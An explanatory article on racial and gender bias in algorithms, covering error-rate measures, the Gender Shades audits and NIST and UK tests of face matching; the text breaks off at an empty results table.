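# Racial and gender bias in face recognition, recidivism scoring, résumé screening and medical algorithms

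## How a score becomes a decision, and how unequal errors are measured

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats groups of people, or in how often it makes mistakes about them. Researchers, journalists and litigants have documented it in software that identifies faces, estimates whether a defendant will offend again, ranks job applicants and selects patients for extra medical care. Most of this software relies on machine learning, in which a developer fits a program to past examples instead of writing all its rules by hand. Many of the arguments about algorithmic bias are over which mistakes to count and which group of people to divide them by when calculating an error rate.

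### From past cases to a decision

A developer begins with records of past cases. Each record holds features, meaning facts available at the time, and a label, the recorded outcome the model should learn to predict. For a tool that predicts recidivism (a return to crime), the features might include age and number of earlier arrests, and the label might be whether police arrested the person again within two years. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The developer then tests the model on records kept out of training, because a model can fit its training cases well and still do badly on new ones.

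The aim of training usually seems neutral, such as making as few mistakes as possible. Roth and Morgenstern begin a textbook chapter on fairness by asking why such an aim would make unfair decisions worse.

For each new person, the model uses the same features to produce a score, which may be a probability, a risk level from 1 to 10 or, in face matching, a measure of how similar two images are. The score has no effect until somebody attaches a rule to it. Often the rule is a threshold, and the system flags everyone who scores at or above it. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, treat the choice of threshold as a separate step after training and testing. Two hospitals could therefore run the same model with different thresholds, and a patient with the same score at both might be treated at only one.

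Scores lead to decisions in different ways. A face-matching program may give a detective a list of similar-looking people, and the detective decides whether to pursue one of them. A judge may weigh a defendant's risk level alongside everything else in the file. A hiring platform may reject low scorers before anyone opens their applications, or only sort the applications so that a recruiter sees the high scorers first. A clinic may enroll top-scoring patients in a program automatically, or ask a doctor to review them.

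### Counting the errors

Suppose a system scores 1,000 people, 300 of whom have the outcome it is meant to predict. It flags 240 of those 300 and 140 of the other 700.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Do not have the outcome | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion table, and most of the standard measures are fractions of its cells:

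- The base rate is the share of people who have the outcome: 300 of 1,000, or 30%.
- The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people without the outcome: 140 of 700, or 20%.
- The false negative rate is the share missed among people with the outcome: 60 of 300, or 20%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome: 240 of 380, or 63%.

The 140 mistaken flags look less serious as a share of the people who should not have been flagged (20%) than as a share of everyone who was (37%). A defendant who will never reoffend has most reason to care about the first figure, while a judge deciding what to do with a flagged defendant needs the second.

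Whether a false positive or a false negative does the damage depends on what a flag brings. If it brings detention, the false positives suffer. If it brings extra medical care, the patients whom the system misses are the ones who lose out. In hiring, where a "positive" is normally an applicant whom the system recommends, a false negative is a capable person who gets no interview. (Searching one photograph against a large collection of faces requires error measures of its own, since each search makes many comparisons.)

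Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. If the operator raises it so that the system flags 180 of the 300 and 70 of the 700, the false positive rate halves to 10% and the positive predictive value rises to 72%, but the false negative rate doubles to 40%. Unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly, no threshold eliminates both errors.

The positive predictive value also depends on the base rate. If both error rates stay at 20% but only 100 of the 1,000 people have the outcome, the system flags 80 of them and 180 of the other 900. The positive predictive value drops from 63% to 31%, although the system is no worse at telling people apart. The drop is severe for rare outcomes. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a 2026 paper on predicting violence, worked this out for COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. In data from Broward County, Florida, which used a broad definition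 of violent offense, 17.3% of all defendants and 47% of flagged defendants went on to commit one. At a base rate of 2%, the projected figure for flagged defendants is 8%, so a court would have to detain about 12 people to prevent one offense.

When base rates differ, a tool can also look equal by one measure and unequal by another. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) show this with invented parole figures in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*. In their example, half of the women and two thirds of the men fail on parole. The false positive and false negative rates are both 40% for each sex. But among people predicted to fail, 40% of the women would have succeeded, compared with 25% of the men. Among people predicted to succeed, 40% of the women and 57% of the men fail. A critic could fairly say that these predictions favor men, even though the error rates are identical.

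Calibration is a property of the score itself, before anyone applies a threshold. If a score is calibrated, a given value corresponds to the same observed chance of the outcome in every group. For example, if police rearrest 60% of the men who score 7, they also rearrest about 60% of the women who score 7. This is desirable because otherwise a judge would have to read a 7 differently for different people. But calibration does not make the error rates equal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a computed example in which a calibrated score with a single threshold has a false positive rate of 26.7% in a group with a 50% base rate and 9.3% in a group with a 30% base rate. This conflict between calibration and equal error rates is central to the dispute over COMPAS.

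### What an overall error rate can hide

Another hypothetical set of 1,000 people has 950 from a large group and 50 from a small one. The system errs on 4% of the large group, which is 38 people, and on 40% of the small group, which is 20 people. Its overall error rate is therefore 5.8%. A buyer who sees only that number would think the product rather good and could not tell that it errs on 40% of the small group.

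Training can both produce and conceal higher error rates for a minority group. When a model is trained to minimize total error, a small improvement for 950 people can reduce that total more than a large improvement for the other 50. Suresh and Guttag point out that even a representative sample can produce a model that is less reliable for a group making up 5% of the population, because the sample contains few examples of that group.

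The obvious remedy is to report errors separately for each group, but estimates for small groups are imprecise. If a system makes 20 errors among 50 people, the usual 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from roughly 26% to 54%, which is enough to establish a problem but not its size. Groups with equal accuracy can also face different kinds of error. A system could be wrong about 20% of each group while wrongly flagging people in one and missing people it should have flagged in the other.

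### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Calculating any of the error measures requires knowing who actually had the outcome. In hiring, nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed, so US regulators have long used a cruder comparison, of selection rates. The selection rate is the share of a group that is selected. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer interviews 60 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women, the selection rates are 30% and 22%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.73.

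The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), which enforces federal job discrimination law, set out the four-fifths rule in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Federal agencies will generally regard an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, so the employer in the example would have to explain the gap. This is only a rule of thumb, and a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying, while a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. For example, if an employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60, but selecting one more woman would raise it to the 0.80 threshold.

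An impact ratio also cannot show whether the rejected applicants deserved to get through, so a disparate impact claim involves further steps. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. The Supreme Court held that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers such practices in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high school education or a passing grade on an intelligence test for jobs in which neither predicted performance well. A plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. The EEOC's *Title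 VII and AI* (2023) discussed how these requirements might apply to selection tools that use AI.

The guidelines are now being phased out. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are unconstitutional, because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent and so push employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that the New Haven fire department discriminated when it threw out a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The worry about pushing employers to decide by race is real, but the opinion goes well beyond it and would treat most selection procedures as job-related from the start.

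The EEOC then announced plans to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), this would remove the agency's method for checking a hiring procedure but would not change Title VII. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, and a growing number of states and cities require bias audits of automated hiring tools.

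### Where a disparity can enter

Unequal errors or selection rates can come from any of five places:

1. Who is in the data: a model has less to learn from when a group supplies few examples, and tends to make more mistakes about its members.
2. What the developer records as the label: an arrest is not the same thing as a crime, and if police patrol one neighborhood more heavily, the same conduct there produces more arrests.
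3. Which features act as proxies: the name of a women's college can bring gender into a model that has no field for it.
4. Where the threshold sits: a single cutoff can produce very different error rates in groups whose scores are spread differently.
5. What people do with the output: a judge may use a score to set the length of a sentence when its developers designed it to predict future crime.

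Identifying the source of a bias matters because a fix for one source may do nothing for another. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One finds that a smile detector misses women's smiles too often, and reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. The other is building a model to rate job candidates from past human ratings, and finds that it seldom rates women as suitable. Collecting more examples of women doesn't help, because the past ratings marked women down and the model learns to do the same. Barocas and Selbst (2016) had already warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that algorithms can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers.

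A skewed label also makes the error rates in the confusion table unreliable, because they are calculated from the recorded outcomes. If the developer checks a recidivism tool against new arrests, and police arrest one group more readily for the same behavior, some of the tool's apparent successes in that group only reflect heavier policing.

### A disparity in a test and a harm in use

A researcher can establish a disparity even if it has harmed no one. One way is to run the software on cases where the truth is known, with enough people from each group to rule out chance, and compare the groups' errors at a stated threshold. Another is a paired test, in which the researcher submits many pairs of applications that are identical except for a sign of race or gender, such as the applicant's name. If the scores differ consistently, that sign caused the difference. Neither method shows that an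 employer or a police force ever acted on such a score.

To show harm in use, an investigator needs evidence that an organization ran the system on real people, that a decision followed from the output, and that the people affected would have fared better without the system. The last part is usually the hardest to show. Police reports, court filings and internal company records can supply it for an individual, and a comparison of decisions before and after a system arrived can supply it for a population. A single wrongful arrest can prove harm to one person, but to show that the system harms one group at a higher rate, an investigator would also have to know how many people in each group the police searched for.

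Suresh and Guttag borrow a distinction between allocative harm, which withholds an opportunity or resource, and representational harm, which demeans a group. An advertising system that shows ads about criminal records more often beside African American names does representational harm even if no employer or lender ever sees the ads.

Outcomes in use can be better or worse than test results suggest. A careful reviewer may catch a wrong match before it harms anyone, while a hurried one may trust the machine over good evidence. The people a system is used on may also differ from those it was tested on. Suresh and Guttag cite Megan Stevenson's study of risk assessment in Kentucky, which found that evaluating the tools in isolation had given a very unrealistic picture of their benefits and costs.

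A system that passes a fairness test can still leave people worse off later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modeled how decisions affect a group over time and found that common fairness criteria do not generally improve the group's position and can harm it. For example, a bank that lowers its threshold to approve more applicants from a disadvantaged group helps those who repay, but those who default end up with a worse credit record than if the bank had turned them down.

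## Gender classification of faces: the Gender Shades audit

Gender classification software predicts whether a person is a man or a woman from a photograph of their face, without identifying them. In the 2010s several companies sold it to developers as part of larger face analysis services. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three of these products and found that they misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The tests took place in April and May 2017, and all three companies have since replaced or withdrawn the software.

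Joy Buolamwini noticed an apparent bias in a face tracker while working on an interactive art installation as a graduate student at MIT, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she told a House committee that face analysis software had failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. Gender classification suited a formal test because the programs gave only two possible answers, which made errors easy to count.

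### A benchmark of parliamentarians

Existing benchmarks, fixed sets of test images with known answers, included too few darker-skinned people for an auditor to compare groups. IJB-A, a US government benchmark from 2015, was supposed to be geographically diverse, but 79.6% of its 500 public figures had lighter skin, and only 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. Adience, a benchmark for gender and age classification, was 86.2% lighter-skinned. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face software, had already found lower accuracy for women in 2015. But it had used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

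Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures, and their governments post the photographs online under permissive licenses. Buolamwini and Gebru chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations toward opposite ends of the range of skin color. Of the people in the set, 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin. The portraits were fairly easy to classify because most people faced the camera in steady light, and the researchers expected higher error rates on ordinary snapshots.

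"Gender Shades" recorded skin type instead of race because people who identify as Black vary widely in skin color and racial categories differ between countries. It used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk and which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Three annotators labeled the portraits, and a dermatologist decided the final skin types. The paper grouped types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker," partly because a label based on a photograph can easily be wrong by one step. The scale is crude for this purpose because three of its six types can describe people usually seen as white. Gender labels were based on names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance, and the two categories did not include nonbinary people.

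### Error rates in 2017

The audit covered services from Microsoft and IBM and a Chinese product, Face++, made by Megvii. The authors included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Asia and from the West each did better on their own populations. The table gives the share of each group that the software misclassified. (The paper calls the share classified correctly "positive predictive value," which is not the usual meaning of that term.)

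| People tested | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| All women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| All lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
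| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

IBM's software misclassified the gender of about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. Its error rates differed by 14.7 percentage points between women and men, by 19.2 points between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people, and by 34.4 points between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The first two gaps are smaller because they average across groups with very different error rates, such as darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women.

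Testing by one trait can also misidentify the problem. Face++ erred on only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, about the same as for lighter-skinned men, and nearly all of its mistakes were about women. Its 16.5% error rate for all darker-skinned people, taken alone, would suggest a general difficulty with dark skin. Gender Shades also broke the results down by individual Fitzpatrick type. Buolamwini told the committee that, in the worst case, the error rate for women reached 47%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

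Differences in photo quality are unlikely to explain most of this gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper, so Gender Shades also analyzed South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and people's skin types varied most. There, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and made no errors on anyone else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of darker-skinned women, and IBM 33.1%. However, the South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, too few to say much about that group.

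### How skewed image sets hide a fault and cause one

A product's overall accuracy depends on who is in the test. Suppose IBM's error rates from the table also held for the people in IJB-A. Darker-skinned women are 4.4% of that set, so a 34.7% error rate among them would add only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. Darker-skinned men would add 1.9 points, lighter-skinned women 1.4 and lighter-skinned men 0.2. The same software would then have an overall error rate of about 5% on IJB-A, compared with 12.1% on the parliamentarians. A company that tested only on IJB-A would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

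Training reduces a model's total error, and mistakes about darker-skinned women add little to that total if the training set contains few of them. The model can then learn to rely on cues that separate men from women among the well-represented faces, such as long hair or lipstick, and these may fail for other women. If the developer tests the model on a held-back part of the same collection, the test has the same skew and can't reveal the problem.

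Darker-skinned people made up between 5.4% and 35.6% of seven prominent face datasets, according to IBM Research figures included in Buolamwini's testimony. But none of the audited companies had said what data they trained on, so outsiders could only infer the cause of the accuracy gaps from models of their own. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on CelebA, a celebrity dataset in which 14.2% of the people have darker skin. It correctly classified 97.5% of lighter-skinned men and 70.5% of darker-skinned women.

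But balancing the training data may not be enough. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained one model on CelebA and another on FairFace, a dataset balanced by race. On a copy of the parliamentary benchmark, both models showed the same pattern as the commercial products.

### Skin tone, hair and makeup

Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin color might be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. They did not claim that skin color alone caused the software's errors. Researchers at IBM and Amazon, which both had a commercial interest in the answer, tested the suggested correlation.

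Muthukumar and colleagues, most of them at IBM, assembled their own version of the benchmark and digitally lightened the skin of the darker-skinned women. IBM's classifier scored each face from 0 (female) to 1 (male), with a threshold of 0.5. Lightening moved the score by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of the women, and only 5 of 212 went from wrong to right. A more realistic lightening method corrected 9. Skin tone alone therefore explained very little of the classifier's error on these faces.

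Hair length did not fully explain the gap between darker- and lighter-skinned women, although 29 of the 33 misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair. The software correctly classified 75% of darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair, compared with 90% and 99.5% of lighter-skinned women. Cropping the hair out of the pictures and using other classifiers did not close the gap either. Further analysis suggested that the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks contributed, as did makeup, which the software treated as strong evidence that a face was female.

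Balakrishnan and colleagues, from Amazon's cloud division, Caltech and MIT, argued that photographs of real people cannot show which trait causes the software's errors, because too many traits occur together. They used an image generator to produce grids of artificial faces in which a chosen trait, such as skin tone or hair length, varied while the others stayed roughly constant. People judged the gender of each face, and the researchers compared these judgments with the software's. They found biases due to gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but not skin color.

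The two studies seem to disagree about hair. A likely explanation is that a classifier uses hair when it is visible and makes similar mistakes from other cues when it is not. The disparity is real whichever cues cause it, but the cues matter for the remedy. Adding thousands of images of dark-skinned women to a training set may achieve little if nearly all of the women have long hair and makeup.

### The re-audit

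Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published it with the names two months later. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, from 34.5% to about 4% for Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM. Overall accuracy also improved, so the companies had not reduced the disparity by making the product worse for everyone else.

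The re-audit added Amazon and a small face recognition company, Kairos. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, but neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

Publicly naming the companies probably helped, since both IBM and Microsoft cited the audit when they announced their updates. But the re-audit does not prove that the original audit caused the improvements, as an article in Communications of the ACM pointed out. Nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's software in 2017, so it may have been improving too. The named companies could also have tuned their software to this particular kind of portrait. The image set was private, but the Gender Shades paper described it in enough detail for others to rebuild it.

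IBM had tested its new version on a replica and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the re-audit. IBM counted only answers that the software gave with more than 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted every answer. In August 2018, IBM's own researchers, Muthukumar and colleagues, tested a classifier that was wrong about 17.5% of darker-skinned women, which is close to the auditors' figure.

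### Amazon's objection

In January 2019, Amazon disputed the result for its product Rekognition, which offers both face analysis, including gender classification, and face matching. Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, argued in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the two rely on different technology and training data, so a test of one could not measure the accuracy of the other. He added that the researchers had used an outdated version and had not stated their confidence threshold. Amazon had run its own test on more than 12,000 images, covering 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy. In *Note to Press* (2019), the technology policy think tank ITIF also accused news organizations of confusing face analysis with face recognition.

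Buolamwini replied that Amazon had not disclosed enough about its test images for anyone to assess the result, that some customers keep using old versions, and that software can be wrong even when it reports high confidence, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She also noted that police can use a guess about gender to narrow a search. One of Amazon's customers supported her point about confidence thresholds. The Washington County Sheriff's Office, which used Rekognition to find leads, told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used one. In April 2019, 26 researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, defended the audit and called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, as reported in Bloomberg's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award Winner*.

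Amazon was right that an error rate for gender classification is not an error rate for identification. Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, found that photographs of people whose gender the software gets wrong are less likely than others to produce a false match and more likely to produce a missed match. The audit therefore could not show how often Rekognition would point police to the wrong person. Measuring that requires direct tests of face matching, like those NIST runs.

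Amazon's other objections were weaker. An update in November 2018 does not refute a measurement made that August. When software has only two possible answers, requiring 99% confidence mostly removes the difficult faces from the count, which lowers the error rate without serving the people with those faces any better.

### Withdrawal, and the problem of consent

IBM shut down its face recognition service and left the market in June 2020, during the US protests over racial injustice. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire features that guess gender, age and emotion. It closed them to new customers immediately and to existing customers a year later. Amazon suspended police use of its face matching in June 2020 but kept gender classification on sale.

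To meet the demand for more diverse faces, IBM had built a collection called Diversity in Faces from photographs that people had posted on Flickr, without asking their permission to use their faces. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), including Buolamwini, warned that an audit of face software can harm the people it is meant to protect.

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) offered an alternative. Sony's AI division created the benchmark, called FHIBE (pronounced "Feebee"), and *Nature* published it in November 2025. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants gave informed consent, were paid, and can later withdraw their data and keep the payment. They also reported their own pronouns and ancestry, so annotators didn't have to guess. The images cost about $308,500, and the checking,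 legal work and data platform cost about $450,000 more, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. A large company can afford a benchmark of this size, but a consent-based training set with millions of images would be much harder to afford.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The FHIBE results are more complicated than those of the 2017 audit. Xiang and colleagues tested models on eight tasks, such as finding a face in a picture or outlining a body. People with darker skin, African ancestry or older faces were more often in the groups with the worst results, but the ranking of groups varied by model. One face detector did worst on men of African ancestry with type II skin, and another on men of European ancestry with type IV. Face detectors were generally more accurate for people who use "she" than for people who use "he." For one detector,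 baldness explained part of the difference.

Results also depended on the benchmark. Models that detect people in a scene were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but more accurate for lighter skin on FACET, an older benchmark. The researchers attributed most of the disparity to images in which part of the body was hidden. In images with most of the body visible, one detector's accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone.

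The study also examined how two general-purpose models handle gender, although gender classification was not among the eight tasks. CLIP, which matches images to text, often misgendered people whose hair did not fit the stereotype, such as men with long hair. BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, got the pronoun wrong five times as often for people who use "she." Both models were already well behind the state of the art in 2025, so these results are weak evidence about newer systems.

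Specialized gender classifiers still do worse on women than on men. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested three free classifiers, InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace, on 26,400 artificial faces generated from prompts that combined a race, a gender and a description such as "trustworthy" or "unhappy." The classifiers misclassified women's faces substantially more often than men's, particularly when the prompt contained a negative word. However, the study counted the gender in the prompt as the correct answer, so if the generator drew a masculine face when asked for an "unattractive" woman, a classifier that labeled the face male was marked wrong.

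Newer tests of vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, tend to examine what a model infers about a person's character or job. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) measured how likely such models were to answer "yes" when asked whether a pictured person had a given trait. For the darkest skin tones, the probability of a "yes" was above average on more than 80% of the negative traits. That figure does not measure the size of the differences, some of which could be small.

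*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changed only the faces in real photographs to isolate their effect, much like a paired test. Across six occupations, the race of the face clearly affected the answers of Meta's Llama 3.2 (p < 0.001; chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand tests). The evidence that race affected the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5 was borderline (p = 0.055). Gender had no clear overall effect on either model.

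## Face matching and its false matches by race and sex

Face matching software decides whether two images show the same person. It can miss a match between two photographs of one person, or falsely match photographs of two different people. In US government tests, the rate of missed matches usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while the rate of false matches often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False match rates were usually higher for women and for people of African or Asian origin. The gap varies greatly between products, and the same product can show a large gap at one match threshold and none at another.

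### From a photograph to a similarity score

According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), most face recognition products find the face in a picture and use a neural network to convert it into a template, a list of numbers that should depend on who the person is and not on the lighting or expression. The developer trains the network on photographs labeled by identity, so that pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce different ones. The network isn't specific to the people in those photographs, so it can also process new faces.

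To compare two faces, the software measures how close their templates are and gives the pair a similarity score. If the score reaches the threshold, the software treats the pair as a match. Each developer chooses its own scale, which may run from 0 to 1 or into the thousands. The score is not a probability, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that both faces belong to the same person.

Verification is a single comparison, such as a phone comparing its user's face with the owner's template or a passport gate comparing a traveler's face with the passport photo. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold for a match.

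In identification, the software compares one image, the probe, with a stored collection of faces, the gallery, and returns the most similar faces. The usual measure of false matches is the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that still return someone at or above the threshold.

Some police forces search without a threshold, so they always receive a list of, say, the 50 most similar faces. If the person isn't in the gallery, all 50 are wrong, so the false positive identification rate is 100% for every group. The outcome then depends on the officer who reviews the list, and Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people often review such lists badly.

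### How a search multiplies a small error

Suppose that the false match rate is *f* and the gallery holds *N* faces. A search for someone who is absent is free of false matches only if the software rejects all *N* faces. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of that is (1 − *f*)^*N*, so the false positive identification rate is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If a gallery holds one million faces and the false match rate is one in ten million, a search has about a 9.5% chance of returning at least one false match. For a group whose false match rate is ten times higher, one in a million, the chance is about 63%. An error rate that hardly matters for unlocking a phone would thus produce false matches in most searches of a large police database.

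When *N* × *f* is small, the formula gives roughly *N* × *f*. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) uses the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match. With 10,000 visitors a day, the staff can expect about five false alarms.

The chance of a false match also depends on who is in the gallery, because software mostly falsely matches people of the same sex and similar origin. In another of NIST's invented examples, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and the software never matches a woman with a man. A search for a woman who isn't in the gallery returns a false match about 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man who isn't, even though the gallery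 holds four times as many men.

NIST warns that this model is wrong for some search algorithms. Some developers adjust each score according to the rest of the gallery. Others arrange the templates in a graph or index so that the software can skip most comparisons. With some of these products, the false positive identification rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. A buyer therefore can't safely predict a search product's errors from its one-to-one results and has to test the search itself.

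### NIST's tests

For the 2019 report, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from US government files: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The images from the first three sources were mostly good portraits, but the border photographs were worse because officials took them quickly and in varying conditions.

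Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other images, NIST used country of birth as a proxy and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. The proxy is reasonable for Poland or Nigeria but would not work for Britain or the United States. Because of it, most of NIST's figures describe people born in West Africa or East Asia, not Black or Asian people born in the West.

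On the application photographs, false match rates were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Rates often differed between countries by a factor of 100. Several algorithms developed in China, however, had low false match rates for East Asians. On the mugshots, rates were highest for American Indians and also elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women had more false matches than men, though this gap was smaller than the one by race, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

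Grother and colleagues also found that a few highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so such differences are not inevitable. NIST's main advice to buyers was to know their own algorithm.

NIST has kept testing new products since. Its December 2025 report describes tests in which algorithms search a gallery of about 728,000 border photographs for matches to about 858,000 high-quality application photographs. The people pictured are divided into eight groups by sex and region of birth (Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia or South Asia). NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who are not in the gallery return a false match, then tests the other groups at the same threshold.

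One algorithm's false match rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women, and 19 times higher for West African women. The rate for East European women was 0.2%, so about two in five searches for an East Asian woman who was not in the gallery returned somebody else. Another algorithm's rates were at most three times the rate for East European women.

The factor of 200 is partly due to the gallery, which gave the software more chances to confuse East Asian women because it held more of them. It held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. NIST suggests dividing each group's rate by its number of people in the gallery to estimate the underlying false match rate. With that correction, the factor for East Asian women falls from 200 to about 60, and the factor for West African women rises from 19 to about 50.

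Age adds to these differences. At a single threshold, one algorithm in NIST's one-to-one test falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

### Why good photographs do not prevent false matches

The two errors have different causes. A missed match happens when two pictures of the same person look too different, because the person has aged or one picture is poor. A camera set for lighter skin can underexpose a dark face and lose detail, and too much light can wash out a pale one. A camera at a fixed height may also photograph a very tall person from below. In the 2019 tests, African Americans and white Americans had the fewest missed matches in mugshots, which police had taken with standardized lighting. In the poorer border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the most. Better cameras and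 lighting can therefore remove much of this disparity.

False matches happen when two strangers' templates are too similar, even if the photos are excellent. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that an algorithm may give pairs of strangers from one group higher similarity scores than pairs from another, possibly because its training images included too few people from the first group. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for East Asians, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

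Most systems apply the same threshold to everyone, since they usually can't adjust it to the person in the probe photo. A group will therefore have more false matches if photos of different people in it get higher similarity scores. Studies can hide this by setting a separate threshold for each group so that the false match rates are equal, and then comparing only how often the system misses true matches. Grother and colleagues complained that most academic papers did this.

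NIST reports large gaps in false matches even without bad photographs. Some critics object that its images are too clean to represent real use, and NIST accepts that it cannot reproduce every kind of bad photograph. Whether poor images widen or narrow those gaps seems to depend on the algorithm, and nobody has yet measured this fully.

### The UK Police National Database

British police use the Police National Database to search about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces make around 25,000 face searches a month, using images from sources such as security cameras, phones and doorbells. The software is Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan, version 5.5. The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test it.

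The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports on searches for 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The probe images included custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures and selfies. The gallery had about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portraits were in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers whose portraits were not.

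With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the laboratory's results with a threshold.

| | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
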